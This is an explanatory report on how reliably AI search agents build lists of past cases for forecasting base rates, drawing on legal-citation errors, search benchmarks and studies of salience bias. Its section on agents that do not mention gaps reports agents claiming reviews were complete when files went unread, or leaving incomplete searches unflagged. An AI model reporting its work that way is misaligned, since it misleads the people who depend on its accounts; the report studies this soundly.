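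Checking citations by machine is hard. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had models look for them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors but had an F1 of 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its flags were false. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt. All the models struggled with the subtler errors.

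Courts keep finding invented precedents in filings. In November 2026, two senior judges of the High Court in London criticized a Crown prosecutor's explanation of how she had come to cite one. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the precedent came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. So people can come across an invented case without choosing to use a chatbot.

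### Why a count of incidents is not an error rate

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. He also said, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

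Small compared with what, though? The number of incidents on record is roughly

$$I = F \times q \times d$$

where $F$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, $q$ is the share of those that contain invented material, and $d$ is the chance that a court notices and writes about it. A count of 400 could come from a million filings with a 1% error rate, of which courts catch 4%. It could equally come from 100,000 filings with a 2% error rate, of which they catch 20%. Nobody knows $F$ or $d$, so the count alone can't reveal $q$.

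The trend has the same problem. A falling count suggests a falling error rate if more people use AI each quarter and courts are as vigilant as before. But the count could also fall because judges have tired of writing about fake citations, or because lawyers are removing more of them before filing, which would help courts without showing that the models had improved.

A delay in recording cases may also explain part of the recent drop. Charlotin's database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures count cases by decision date, the November numbers imply 1,406 decisions by the end of March and, at an even pace, about 225 more by 17 May. That makes about 1,630, so roughly 175 decisions must have been added later. The fourth-quarter figure will probably rise in the same way. The fall from the first quarter to the second is less affected by this delay, but it is only 6%.

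The number of known incidents varies by source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three counts of US decisions from early June.

| Source | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The sources nearly agree on the number of federal cases but differ by more than two to one on state cases. State courts account for 32% of the incidents in Charlotin and 19% in Westlaw. Their inclusion rules differ somewhat, but uneven omission would also produce such a gap. All three sources contain only incidents that a court caught and reported.

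Researchers can measure invented references better in scientific papers than in court filings, because they can check every reference, whether or not anyone has complained about it. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented ones in 2025 alone. The rate for 2025 must have been above 1.3 per thousand, because the 111 million also include references from other years. This rate covers all papers, including those written without AI.

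### From legal briefs to reference classes

Invented legal cases look real because their parts are plausible. The invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a court, a year and an opinion full of further citations. A real but unrelated case from 2008, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, has a similar name, so a hasty search would turn something up. A made-up bank failure or coup attempt could pass as real in the same way, with a believable name and date and a similar real event.

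A fake case can also end up in a real source. The judge in *Mata* attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within days, according to the UNC Law Library. Few websites have editors who would remove an invented coup, so finding a precedent on a web page is weaker evidence than finding it in a court's own records.

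When a forecaster can't find a precedent, that is weaker evidence that it was invented than when a lawyer can't find a case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million on file. If a recent federal decision is missing from such a collection, something is probably wrong with the citation. Most kinds of precedent that forecasters use have no such register, and a small bank that failed in 1962 may have left no trace online. Forecasters also rarely have an opponent who gains by exposing a bad precedent.

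The biggest difference is that a lawyer needs only a few cases that support an argument, while a forecaster needs the whole class, including the cases that point the other way. The merger search described at the start found most of the blocked mergers but fewer than half of the others. That list would give a lawyer arguing against a merger more than enough cases, but it would nearly double a forecaster's estimate of the base rate.

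## Filling a reference class from the open web

Without a register, a forecaster has to collect a reference class from scattered web pages. The forecaster can use a search agent, which is a language model that issues searches, reads documents and decides when to stop. The agent doesn't have to recall the cases from memory, but it usually has no way to determine how many there are to find.

### A test of list-building

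Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of work directly in *Deep Research Bench*. About 40% of the benchmark's 89 problems come from AI-assisted research that their employer, FutureSearch, does for clients. Skilled people worked out the answers in advance. One of the eight problem types, "Populate Reference Class", calls for a list of all cases that fit a description.

One such problem is to list the functioning satellites that have been in accidental high-speed collisions. Another is to list the existing and planned AI datacenters in the United States with at least 100,000 AI chips or one gigawatt of peak power draw.

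Some reference classes come with a list of candidates. To find out which US government departments have suffered cybersecurity breaches, an agent can check each department in turn and stop after the last. There is no similar list for pathogens that escaped from laboratories, so the agent has to search for the escapes themselves without knowing how many there are. Bosse and colleagues note that people need hours or days for these problems and often remain unsure whether they have missed something.

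When a complete list was possible, the researchers scored the agent's answer by precision, recall and F1. For the other problems, they used only recall, generally capped the number of items, and counted only cases that any reasonable answer of that length would contain. An agent can therefore get full marks on one of these problems while missing most of the obscure cases.

The agents could search Google and read pages, either on the live web or in a frozen copy that keeps the test repeatable. For a typical reference-class problem, the copy held about 16,000 pages. The prompts were a few sentences long and did not tell the agent to be thorough, because people seldom include that instruction when they use these tools. The scores therefore reflect the agents' default behavior, and better instructions might raise them.

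### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, averaged 0.51 on the live web and 0.46 on the frozen copy across all eight types of problem. Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score only about 0.8, because the answer key and the marking contain errors and subjective judgments. They think a smart generalist with plenty of time would reach that level.

Bosse and colleagues chart the scores for the reference-class problems but don't give the numbers. Average scores would be imprecise anyway, because there were only ten of these problems and each agent attempted them twice. If scores on single problems have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over ten has a standard error of about 0.1, so a gap of 0.1 between two models would be weak evidence that one was better. They also warn against comparing scores across problem types, so the results don't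 show whether building a reference class is harder than, for example, finding a single number.

FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* (2026), a page with results from several of the company's tests, includes June 2026 scores on an enlarged Deep Research Bench with 169 problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.553, and cost about 50 cents per problem. On the same leaderboard o3 scores 0.452, so the gain over o3 was about 0.10. Comparing 0.553 with the previous year's 0.51 would give less than half that gain, but FutureSearch (2025) had cautioned that scores from the paper and the running leaderboard are not directly comparable, because it had changed both the problems and the agent software.

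The leaderboard doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which FutureSearch tested on forecasting questions that summer, or any later model. Guessing their scores from the trend is risky. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 0.502, below the older Opus 4.6.

### Faults in the searches

Bosse and colleagues also read the agents' work step by step. Agents could take up to 50 actions but averaged between 5 and 15 rounds, and they often accepted the first plausible answer they found. In one case, o3 wrote that the necessary data was unavailable and returned a guess without running any searches.

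Even a fairly systematic search could start too narrowly. An o3 agent asked to find facilities that met certain criteria ran one general search and then checked each facility in the results. Bosse and colleagues would instead have listed the companies that might own such a facility and searched for each one. The agent's method is likely to miss any facility that the first search didn't return.

The agents' queries also followed the wording of the problem too closely. A search for "pathogens that escaped from laboratories" may well miss a medical report on a "laboratory-acquired infection". Sometimes the agents put a long query in quotation marks, which requires an exact match, and got no results. They also put several names into one query when each name was likely to appear in a different document.

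The models also accepted wrong answers too easily. Bosse and colleagues attribute perhaps 5 to 10% of the best models' failures to inferences that a moderately intelligent person would never make. For instance, o3 accepted a poor version of a statistic when the second result of its search was a much better source. In a reference class, the same carelessness lets in cases that don't belong. The user may get no warning of the error. On problems that called for a single number, someone at FutureSearch estimated from a look at the results that 70 to 80% of failures were wrong answers and the rest were refusals.

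Agents also lost track of what they had found. In a typical case, an agent saw a link to an article and later searched for the same article. This matters for lists, because the agent has to keep track of a precedent it finds early until it writes the final answer many steps later.

To measure some of these faults, the researchers had o3 examine 16 to 32 runs by each of six agents. Forgetting affected 36% of GPT-4 Turbo's steps but 11% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning enabled. Their hallucination rates were similar, at 1.9% and 1.4%. These rates count made-up content in searches and other tool calls, so they don't measure how many invented cases reached the final answers.

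A regression of scores on the rates of three faults gave coefficients of −0.84 for forgetting (p = 0.014), −0.65 for hallucination (p = 0.055) and −0.17 for repeating the same search or page request (p = 0.63). Forgetting was therefore the best predictor of a low score, but its lead over hallucination is uncertain, because the two coefficients differ by only 0.19 and their p-values imply a standard error of about 0.34 for each.

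The three faults together explained about 9% of the variation in scores, or 13% on data held back for testing. Most of the difference between good and bad runs therefore came from something else, possibly the choice of where to search. The regression also can't show that forgetting caused the low scores, since harder problems might lead to both.

### Lists that stop short and lists with padding

An agent can miss cases by stopping too soon, or add doubtful ones to avoid missing any. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 900 questions, many of which have lists as answers. One requires a list of all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

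In January 2026 the best system was Google's Gemini Deep Research agent, with an F1 of 81.9%. It answered 66% of the questions exactly right. On another 10% it found every correct item but added some that didn't belong, on a further 10% it found no correct items, and on the remaining 14% or so it found only some of them. Gupta and colleagues call adding incorrect items hedging. For example, an agent that lists Pluto with the eight planets has perfect recall and still has a precision of 0.89.

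Some lists were incomplete because of a technical obstacle. When asked about the punctuality of US airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data, but it couldn't open the file and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, continued with other sources and got part of the answer.

Scores have risen a great deal since. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's blog post on Anthropic's published results, reports 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5. LLM Reference's score tracker, *DeepSearchQA* (2026), lists an F1 of 95.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July.

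Forecasters shouldn't expect 95% on their own reference classes, though. Gupta and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, and many of the remaining ones name the source, such as the World Bank or Eurostat. An agent that knows where the table is and what counts as a match avoids much of the difficulty of the satellite problem. The questions are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

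### Right cases, wrong details

A base rate requires the outcome of each case as well as its name. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could fill in whole tables. One of its 200 tasks is to list all 533 Taylor Swift concerts from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue of each. A table passed only if every cell was right. The best system passed on 5% of the tasks, and people working alone passed on about 20%. But with enough retries, the F1 for single items approached 80%, so a failed table could still consist mostly of correct facts.

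*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) measured separately whether agents found the right cases and whether they got the details right. The benchmark has 228 tables on Korean topics. For one table, the agent has to name the elected head of each of 17 provinces after two elections (34 rows) and add details such as party, turnout and the winner's age. Item F1 measures whether the agent found the right rows, column F1 measures whether individual details are correct, and row F1 gives credit only for rows with no errors. The table shows scores for four of the 20 models, in percent.

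| Model | Item F1 | Column F1 | Row F1 | Tables without any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.6 | 75.6 | 51.6 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 66.6 | 26.6 | 15.9 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 found nearly all the cases but got only about half of the rows entirely right. Claude Opus 4.7 had a substantially wrong set of rows in 18% of the tables, and an essentially right set with at least one wrong detail in another 66%. A forecaster who checked only the names on such a list would find few errors.

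Often the names are on one page and the details on many others. In the election table, the results page gives the winners and their parties, but the agent has to look up each winner's age elsewhere. GPT-5.5's row F1 was 75.1 when a single page held the whole table and 50.8 when it didn't, although the single-page tables were also simpler in other ways. Information about precedents is probably scattered in the same way. An encyclopedia may list a country's coup attempts on one page, while the evidence on whether each succeeded, and by what definition, is spread over dozens.

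Row F1 is stricter than most forecasts require, because a row counts as wrong if any of its six details is wrong. Some of the errors are only differences in wording. When a second model reviewed the rejected names, places and free text, it accepted 35% of GPT-5.5's as equivalent to the right answer. But accepting such answers raised row F1 by less than five points for the nine models with published corrections. The answer key may also contain mistakes, since an AI agent compiled it and a native speaker checked only a sample.

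For a base rate, the accuracy of the outcome column matters most. Jeong broke down the column scores of three models by type of detail. Dates scored highest, at 58%. Details with a fixed set of options, the type most similar to an outcome such as "blocked" or "approved", scored 51%.

If an agent finds all 200 mergers in the earlier example, where the true base rate is 10%, and records the right outcome for 75% of the blocked mergers and 75% of the others, its list will show 60 mergers as blocked, 45 of them wrongly. That gives a base rate of 30%. An accuracy of 75% may be too pessimistic for mergers, because their outcomes are easier to look up than a provincial governor's age. An agent could also leave doubtful outcomes blank.

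### When to stop searching

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) shows how much the size of the budget matters. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, ran the DeepSearchQA questions with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. The table gives the percentage of questions answered completely and with no extras. All runs used the same search provider, Parallel, but not every run covered all 900 questions.

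| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.8 | 58.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.0 | 51.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.5 | 49.5 | 63.0 |

All four models did much better with more turns, and none had clearly leveled off at 25 turns. Claude Opus 5's cost per question rose from $0.12 to $3.32. These agents saw only excerpts from search results and couldn't open the pages, so their scores are lower than a full research agent's would be. Scoring was also all-or-nothing, so a list with 19 of 20 cases counts as a failure even though it would be very useful to a forecaster.

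Some failures were far worse. One question asked which universities appeared in three rankings, and the right answer had five names. The agent never searched separately for one of the rankings and returned only Harvard and Yale. But it reported 55% confidence, which a careful user could have taken as a reason to keep searching.

Giving an agent a larger search budget generally helps, but the number of searches an agent made is a poor guide to whether its list is complete. In Jeong's results, Qwen3.6 averaged 66 tool calls per table and had a row F1 of only 16%, while GPT-5.5 made 33 calls and scored highest. This seems to count against larger budgets, but Jeong compared different models, and weak models may search a lot because they keep failing. OpenRouter gave the same model different budgets, which better tests whether a forecaster should pay for a longer search.

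Another common rule is to stop when new searches no longer turn up new cases. This works badly if the searches resemble each other. Suppose there have been 40 pathogen escapes. The press described 25 of them in the same words the agent uses in its queries, and each search has a 50% chance of finding any given one. The other 15 appear only in medical journals under different terms, and each search has a 2% chance of finding any given one. After eight searches, the agent will on average have found nearly all of the 25 but only about two of the 15. The ninth search then has a 74% chance of finding nothing new, and the chance that the ninth, tenth and eleventh all find nothing new is 42%. An agent that stops at that point has missed about a third of the class. Real searches with similar wording overlap more than this example assumes, because they return many of the same pages.

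An agent can better judge when to stop searching if it has a list of candidates. In Ko-WideSearch, item F1 held steady or rose on the hardest tables, where the rows form a grid such as every team in every season. Larger tables were no harder than small ones. The agents could work through the grid and see which rows were still empty.

A forecaster can also divide an open-ended class into a grid, for example by having the agent search for laboratory escapes separately in each country and decade, using several different terms. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between not having found something yet and its not existing, and an empty cell doesn't prove that nothing happened there. But the grid shows where the agent looked, so someone can search the suspicious gaps again.

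## Finding every relevant case in a closed archive

In a closed archive, unlike on the open web, researchers can label every document in advance and measure recall directly. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) built ten such archives from existing datasets, each with between 4,676 and 290,956 documents. The agent gets a question and the archive but no internet access, and must return every matching document. A forecaster faces much the same task if she has all of a regulator's accident reports and wants to know how many involved a fire.

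### A legal task and a medical task

The legal archive has about 60,000 passages of 300 words from US federal court decisions. Each passage had a citation in the middle, which Zhang and colleagues blanked out along with every other mention of the cited case. The agent has to find all the passages where the missing case is *United States v. Leon*, and do the same for three other Supreme Court decisions. Searching for "Leon" won't find these passages, so the agent has to recognize their legal content, such as a discussion of when police may rely in good faith on a defective warrant.

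The medical archive has 7,108 articles, each describing at least one harmful drug reaction. The agent has to find the articles where a particular reaction, such as acute kidney injury, was part of the harm. An article counts as a target if the matching safety report to the US Food and Drug Administration lists that reaction. Keywords can mislead here too, because an article may say "fever" where the question says "pyrexia", or may mention a low platelet count that the patient had before taking any drug.

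Zhang and colleagues wanted targets to be rare, at around 5% of the documents. For the medical archive, they kept all 1,559 articles with at least one of five target reactions and added enough other articles that each reaction applied to 4.1% to 6.5% of the total. The legal archive combines the passages citing the four target cases with 47,275 passages citing 73 other cases on police searches and related topics, so each target case accounts for 3.7% to 8.4% of the archive. For most of the other archives, they discarded surplus target documents.

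### Searching and judging

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Each model searched ten random halves of each archive. In a much easier test, each model classified only 100 documents per task, half of them targets. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Precision, archive | Recall, archive | F1, archive | Precision, 100 documents | Recall, 100 documents | F1, 100 documents |
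|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 64.4 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 94.0 |

Scores varied a lot by task. On the legal task, Claude Opus 5.5 found 77% of the relevant passages and GPT-6.1 Sol found 52%, both with precision above 90%. On the medical task, all three models found 75% to 78% of the relevant passages, but their precision was between 37% and 48%.

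The test with 100 documents helps show whether an agent misses a target because it doesn't recognize it or because it never looks at it. Zhang and colleagues adapted the comparison from *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026), which reports an extreme case in transcripts of congressional hearings. An agent running on GPT-5.2 put the right passage in its top ten results for 18.5% of queries. When the researchers made sure the right passage was among the candidates, GPT-5.2 ranked it in the top ten 96% of the time.

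In MExAS, all three models recognized about 93% of the targets in the small sample but returned only 63 to 82% of them from the archives. For the two GPT models, most of that gap must come from searching. The gap is harder to attribute for Claude Opus 5.5 because it left most of the reading to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which may be worse at recognizing targets.

The drop of about 30 points in F1 exaggerates the effect of searching, because precision falls when targets are rarer, even if a model judges each document just as well. In the small sample, GPT-6.1 Sol accepted about 7% of the non-target documents. With the same error rates in an archive of 10,000 documents with 500 targets, it would accept 466 targets and about 690 non-targets. Precision would be 40% and F1 56%, even if the model had read every document. GPT-6.1 Sol's actual F1 was also 56%, but with higher precision and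 lower recall. Recall is therefore a fairer measure of the effect of searching than F1.

A model can also misjudge how rare the relevant cases are. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told its helpers that perhaps half of a set of clinical notes contained a medical error, when the true figure was 3.8%. It then had a second group of helpers, using the same kind of model, check every note again, but this removed few of the mistakes. The final list had 87 real errors and 85 false positives, 71 of which both groups had flagged.

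### Writing rules or reading everything

The GPT models mostly searched by writing rules. The largest archive has 290,956 documents, each a short passage paired with a statement, and the agent has to find the ones in which the passage contradicts the statement. GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 documents and wrote a program that looked for cues such as negations and clashing dates. It ran the program on the whole archive, checked samples of the matches and refined the rules. About 99% of the documents never appeared in any output shown to the model, and its recall was 18%.

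Rules miss targets that lack the expected cue. One archive includes 305 programs that an online judge had rejected, 221 of which pass all the samples in the problem descriptions and fail only on hidden tests. GPT-6.1 Sol ran the programs on the sample inputs and missed 197 of those 221. In another archive, GPT-6 Astra missed a claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings because its rule compared words and both numbers were in the evidence. When at least half of a target's distinctive text had reached a model, the agent returned that target 91% of the time.

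Claude Opus 5.5 instead divided the archive among sub-agents, separate copies of a model that each read one part and report back. It did this in 99 of its 100 runs, typically with more than 50 sub-agents. Its recall on the full archive of contradictions was 80%, partly because it accepted 5,161 doubtful documents after sampling 30.

This approach was expensive. One search of all ten half-size archives cost an average of $317 with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $173 for GPT-6 Astra and $36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 and its sub-agents processed about two and a half times as much text as the archives contained, while the GPT models processed less than a tenth as much.

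Even Claude Opus 5.5 fell back on rules for the legal and medical tasks. In one medical run, it filtered the articles by keyword, then had sub-agents rate how likely each remaining article was to qualify, based on the title, part of the abstract and up to seven matching sentences. Of the 232 targets it missed, 196 had passed the keyword filter but were rated too low. One was about a Covid patient with a low platelet count. The sub-agent wasn't given a later sentence in the article that raised the possibility that a drug was to blame.

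### Larger archives and a cheap reader

When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents only a tenth of each archive, recall was 80% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 84% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On the full archives, recall fell to 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53% for GPT-6 Astra, but only to 81% for Claude Opus 5.5. Precision changed little. The GPT models didn't read more to make up for the extra documents. In the archive of contradictions, GPT-6.1 Sol read most of the text in 4,510 documents when the archive was a quarter of its full size, but in only 1,338 at full size.

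Lower recall in larger archives could create a false trend. Suppose fires account for a constant share of accident reports, but the archive for the 2010s is ten times the size of the one for the 1980s. If an agent searches each decade separately and finds 80% of the fires in the 1980s archive but only 48% of those in the 2010s archive, the share of fires will appear to drop by 40%. Dividing the larger archive into parts the size of the smaller one should help.

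Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, in which GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, read every document in batches of up to 20. On one half of each archive, its recall was 80.8% and its precision 43.5%, and the total cost was about $29. It found nearly as many targets as Claude Opus 5.5 for less than a tenth of the cost.

Based on its scores, GPT-6 Luna would select 404 correct documents and 525 wrong ones from an archive with 500 targets among 10,000 documents. A stronger model could then check these 929 documents instead of all 10,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest such a second step but didn't test it. It would remove false entries but couldn't recover the 96 targets that GPT-6 Luna had rejected.

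Reading everything doesn't guarantee high recall either. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) had models judge the titles and abstracts of 34,528 papers that researchers had already screened for 24 literature reviews. About 12% of the papers were relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 53% of the relevant ones and Qwen 3.6 Plus missed 48%, and slightly more than half of the papers they accepted were irrelevant. The models may have missed some papers because abstracts don't always contain the information needed to apply a review's criteria.

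In the same data, precision was much lower when relevant papers were rare. Across the nine models that screened the full set, average precision was 89% for a review in which 62% of the papers were relevant, but 5% for one in which 1% were.

### When an agent doesn't mention the gaps

Zhang and colleagues found that the agents' final messages in 184 of the 200 Codex runs did not warn that the search might be incomplete. The best of the other 16 were very clear, and one read "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". Claude Opus 5.5's final messages included such a warning in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned only a limitation of its method in another 27. The instructions were to return a list, not to describe the search, so the GPT models' missing warnings were omissions rather than false claims.

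Models asked to report how they searched an archive don't reliably do so honestly. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files and report how they had done it. Each set was small enough for the model to read all at once. In 68% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. About half of the reports on those incomplete reviews claimed that the review was complete, and more than a quarter didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, so the rates may be lower on easier tasks.

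An agent's failure to report missing cases is especially harmful when the forecaster already knows the size of the archive. Even if the agent misses all kinds of cases at the same rate, the share comes out too low, because the missed cases are left out of the numerator but still counted in the denominator. If 500 of 10,000 accident reports involve a fire, the true share is 5%. An agent with GPT-6.1 Sol's recall on full archives would find about 242 of those 500. After removing any false entries, the forecaster would divide 242 by 10,000 and get a base rate of 2.4%. She would in effect treat the other 9,758 reports as accidents without a fire, although the agent had never read most of them.

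If the agent had reported this, she could have paid for a fuller search or treated 2.4% as a minimum. A measured recall would be even better, because she could use it to correct the count. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), courts have for over a decade accepted software that finds relevant documents for lawsuits, because people can measure its reliability on labeled samples. Claude Opus 5.5's warnings are useful, but she can't tell from a warning that some cases may be missing whether to add 5% to the count or double it.

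### Faulty labels, and documents that aren't events

The MExAS scores depend on labels from older datasets, and some of those labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol review 1,000 documents that had counted as wrong inclusions, and it classified 58.5% of them as targets. One medical article, for example, plainly reported a low platelet count as a side effect, but the safety report didn't list it. If these classifications are right, the agents' average precision was closer to 85% than to 64%. Their true recall is also uncertain, because nobody checked the documents they left out for unlabeled targets.

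In one archive, the agents had to find claims that the accompanying Wikipedia articles didn't support. The labels marked 4% of the claims as unsupported. The agents returned about 15%, so most of their answers counted as wrong, but the reviewing model judged 95% of those answers correct. If it was right, at least 15% of the claims were unsupported, and the agents' lists would have given a much more accurate base rate than the labels. The reviewing model found no label errors for the legal citations.

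Human experts also disagree about what belongs on a list. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, analyzed reviews of 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. The first reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the first reviewers had accepted. A generative AI tool that labeled every document had a recall of 88% and a precision of 29% when measured against the expert's choices, but both figures could be quite different if measured against another expert's. A forecaster can reduce this problem by defining the reference class so that it leaves little to interpretation.

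A forecaster also has to turn the archive's documents into a list of events. One fire may appear in ten reports and another in none. To merge the reports that describe the same fire, she has to compare documents with each other, whereas the agents in MExAS could judge most documents one at a time. Comparison may be harder at scale. In *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026), a small model's performance fell much faster as the collection grew on tasks that required comparing documents.

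Recall for documents can also differ from recall for events. Suppose 20 of 100 fires have ten reports each and the other 80 have only one. A search that finds a random half of the reports will find practically all of the 20 but only about 40 of the 80. The heavily reported fires will then make up a third of the fires found, although they were a fifth of all fires.

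## Why well-known cases are over-represented

A fire with ten reports is easier to find than a fire with one, even in a closed archive. Differences in coverage are much larger on the open web and in a model's memory. They lead to salience bias, where lists of past cases over-represent famous or heavily covered ones. The bias builds up in stages, as people write more about some events than others, models learn repeated facts better, and search engines rank heavily linked pages higher.

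### From events to text to memory

*TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall notable events, starts from Wikipedia's yearly pages for each country. For 2015 to 2025, these pages list many times more events for the United States and the United Kingdom than for the average country. Most African countries are in the two lowest tiers by number of events.

Specialist documents also repeatedly cover the same cases. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) describes disaster records that a language model extracted from United Nations reports. Only 67 of the dated documents appeared before 2000, but 22% of the dated records concern disasters before 2000, because later reports revisit them as case studies. Each record represents a mention, so a much-discussed disaster can appear many times. According to the paper, the collection may over-represent disasters discussed repeatedly for their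 impact or policy significance.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues were among the first to measure how repetition affects what a model remembers. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of the model BLOOM-176B rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of documents went from 10 to 10,000. To test whether rare facts are simply harder, they also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, so repetition itself appears to help.

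They also found that five large text collections tend to repeat the same facts, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Asking several models is therefore unlikely to fill the gaps, because most of them will have seen little about the same obscure cases.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured the popularity of each question's subject by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, out of 14,000, a model with six billion parameters got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models had improved mainly on popular subjects.

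Newer models also recall less about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested them on 600 entities, measuring each entity's popularity by the number of facts about it in the Wikidata database. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for the least popular group to 0.39 for the most popular. Its precision was at least 0.74 in all three groups, so for obscure subjects the model mostly left facts out rather than getting more of them wrong.

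In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), 36 models answered questions about 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. A model recognized an event if it stated a specific, correct fact that the question hadn't supplied. An event's peak daily Wikipedia page views explained about a third of the variation in recognition, and how long the interest lasted added less than 5 percentage points. Li and Shi think the peak matters because people write most of the documents about an event then. A famine that drew modest attention for a year could therefore be harder for a model to recall than a plane crash with the same total readership. Every event in this test had its own Wikipedia article with at least 1,000 views in a year, and many precedents have less coverage than that.

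When a model has too little information about an event, it may also invent a replacement. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, give an example in which a model had to write a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The intended event was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym, which the authorities had hidden, but the model described a dam breach that never happened.

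Search can offset some of this, because one good page about an obscure case may be enough. Mallen and colleagues found that a small model with a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat GPT-3 on the least popular questions. But search engines also favor famous cases. PageRank, the method Google's founders built their search engine on, scores a page higher if many important pages link to it. A famous coup also has more pages that a query could match. Kandpal and colleagues report that retrieval systems still depend mildly on the number of relevant documents. This evidence is weaker than their evidence about model memory, and it doesn't isolate the effect of links.

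### Who gets credit in which language

A case can be famous in one language and obscure in another. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (*Same question, different history*, 2026) studied this using 21 inventions and discoveries claimed by people from different countries. They asked 11 models about each in 12 languages, five times per question, and collected about 75,900 answers in June 2026. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?"), while others named two claimants and asked which deserved the credit.

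A language model then recorded which claimants each answer named, and a second model made the same decision in 98.4% of cases. The main analysis covers 49 focal claimants, the principal rivals in each dispute. Each is paired with the language of the country most closely identified with the claim. The table shows the percentage of answers that named each of eight focal claimants.

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Associated language | Asked in that language | Asked in other languages |
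|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | Korean | 71 | 59 |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86 | 87 |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68 | 69 |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99 | 98 |

The models named the most famous claimants almost every time, whatever the language. Several lesser-known claimants came up more often in their own language, but most of them also appeared in more than half of the answers in other languages. The average gain from using a claimant's own language was 6.3 points. Popov's gain was by far the largest, at 37 points, while Scheele and Paulescu showed no gain.

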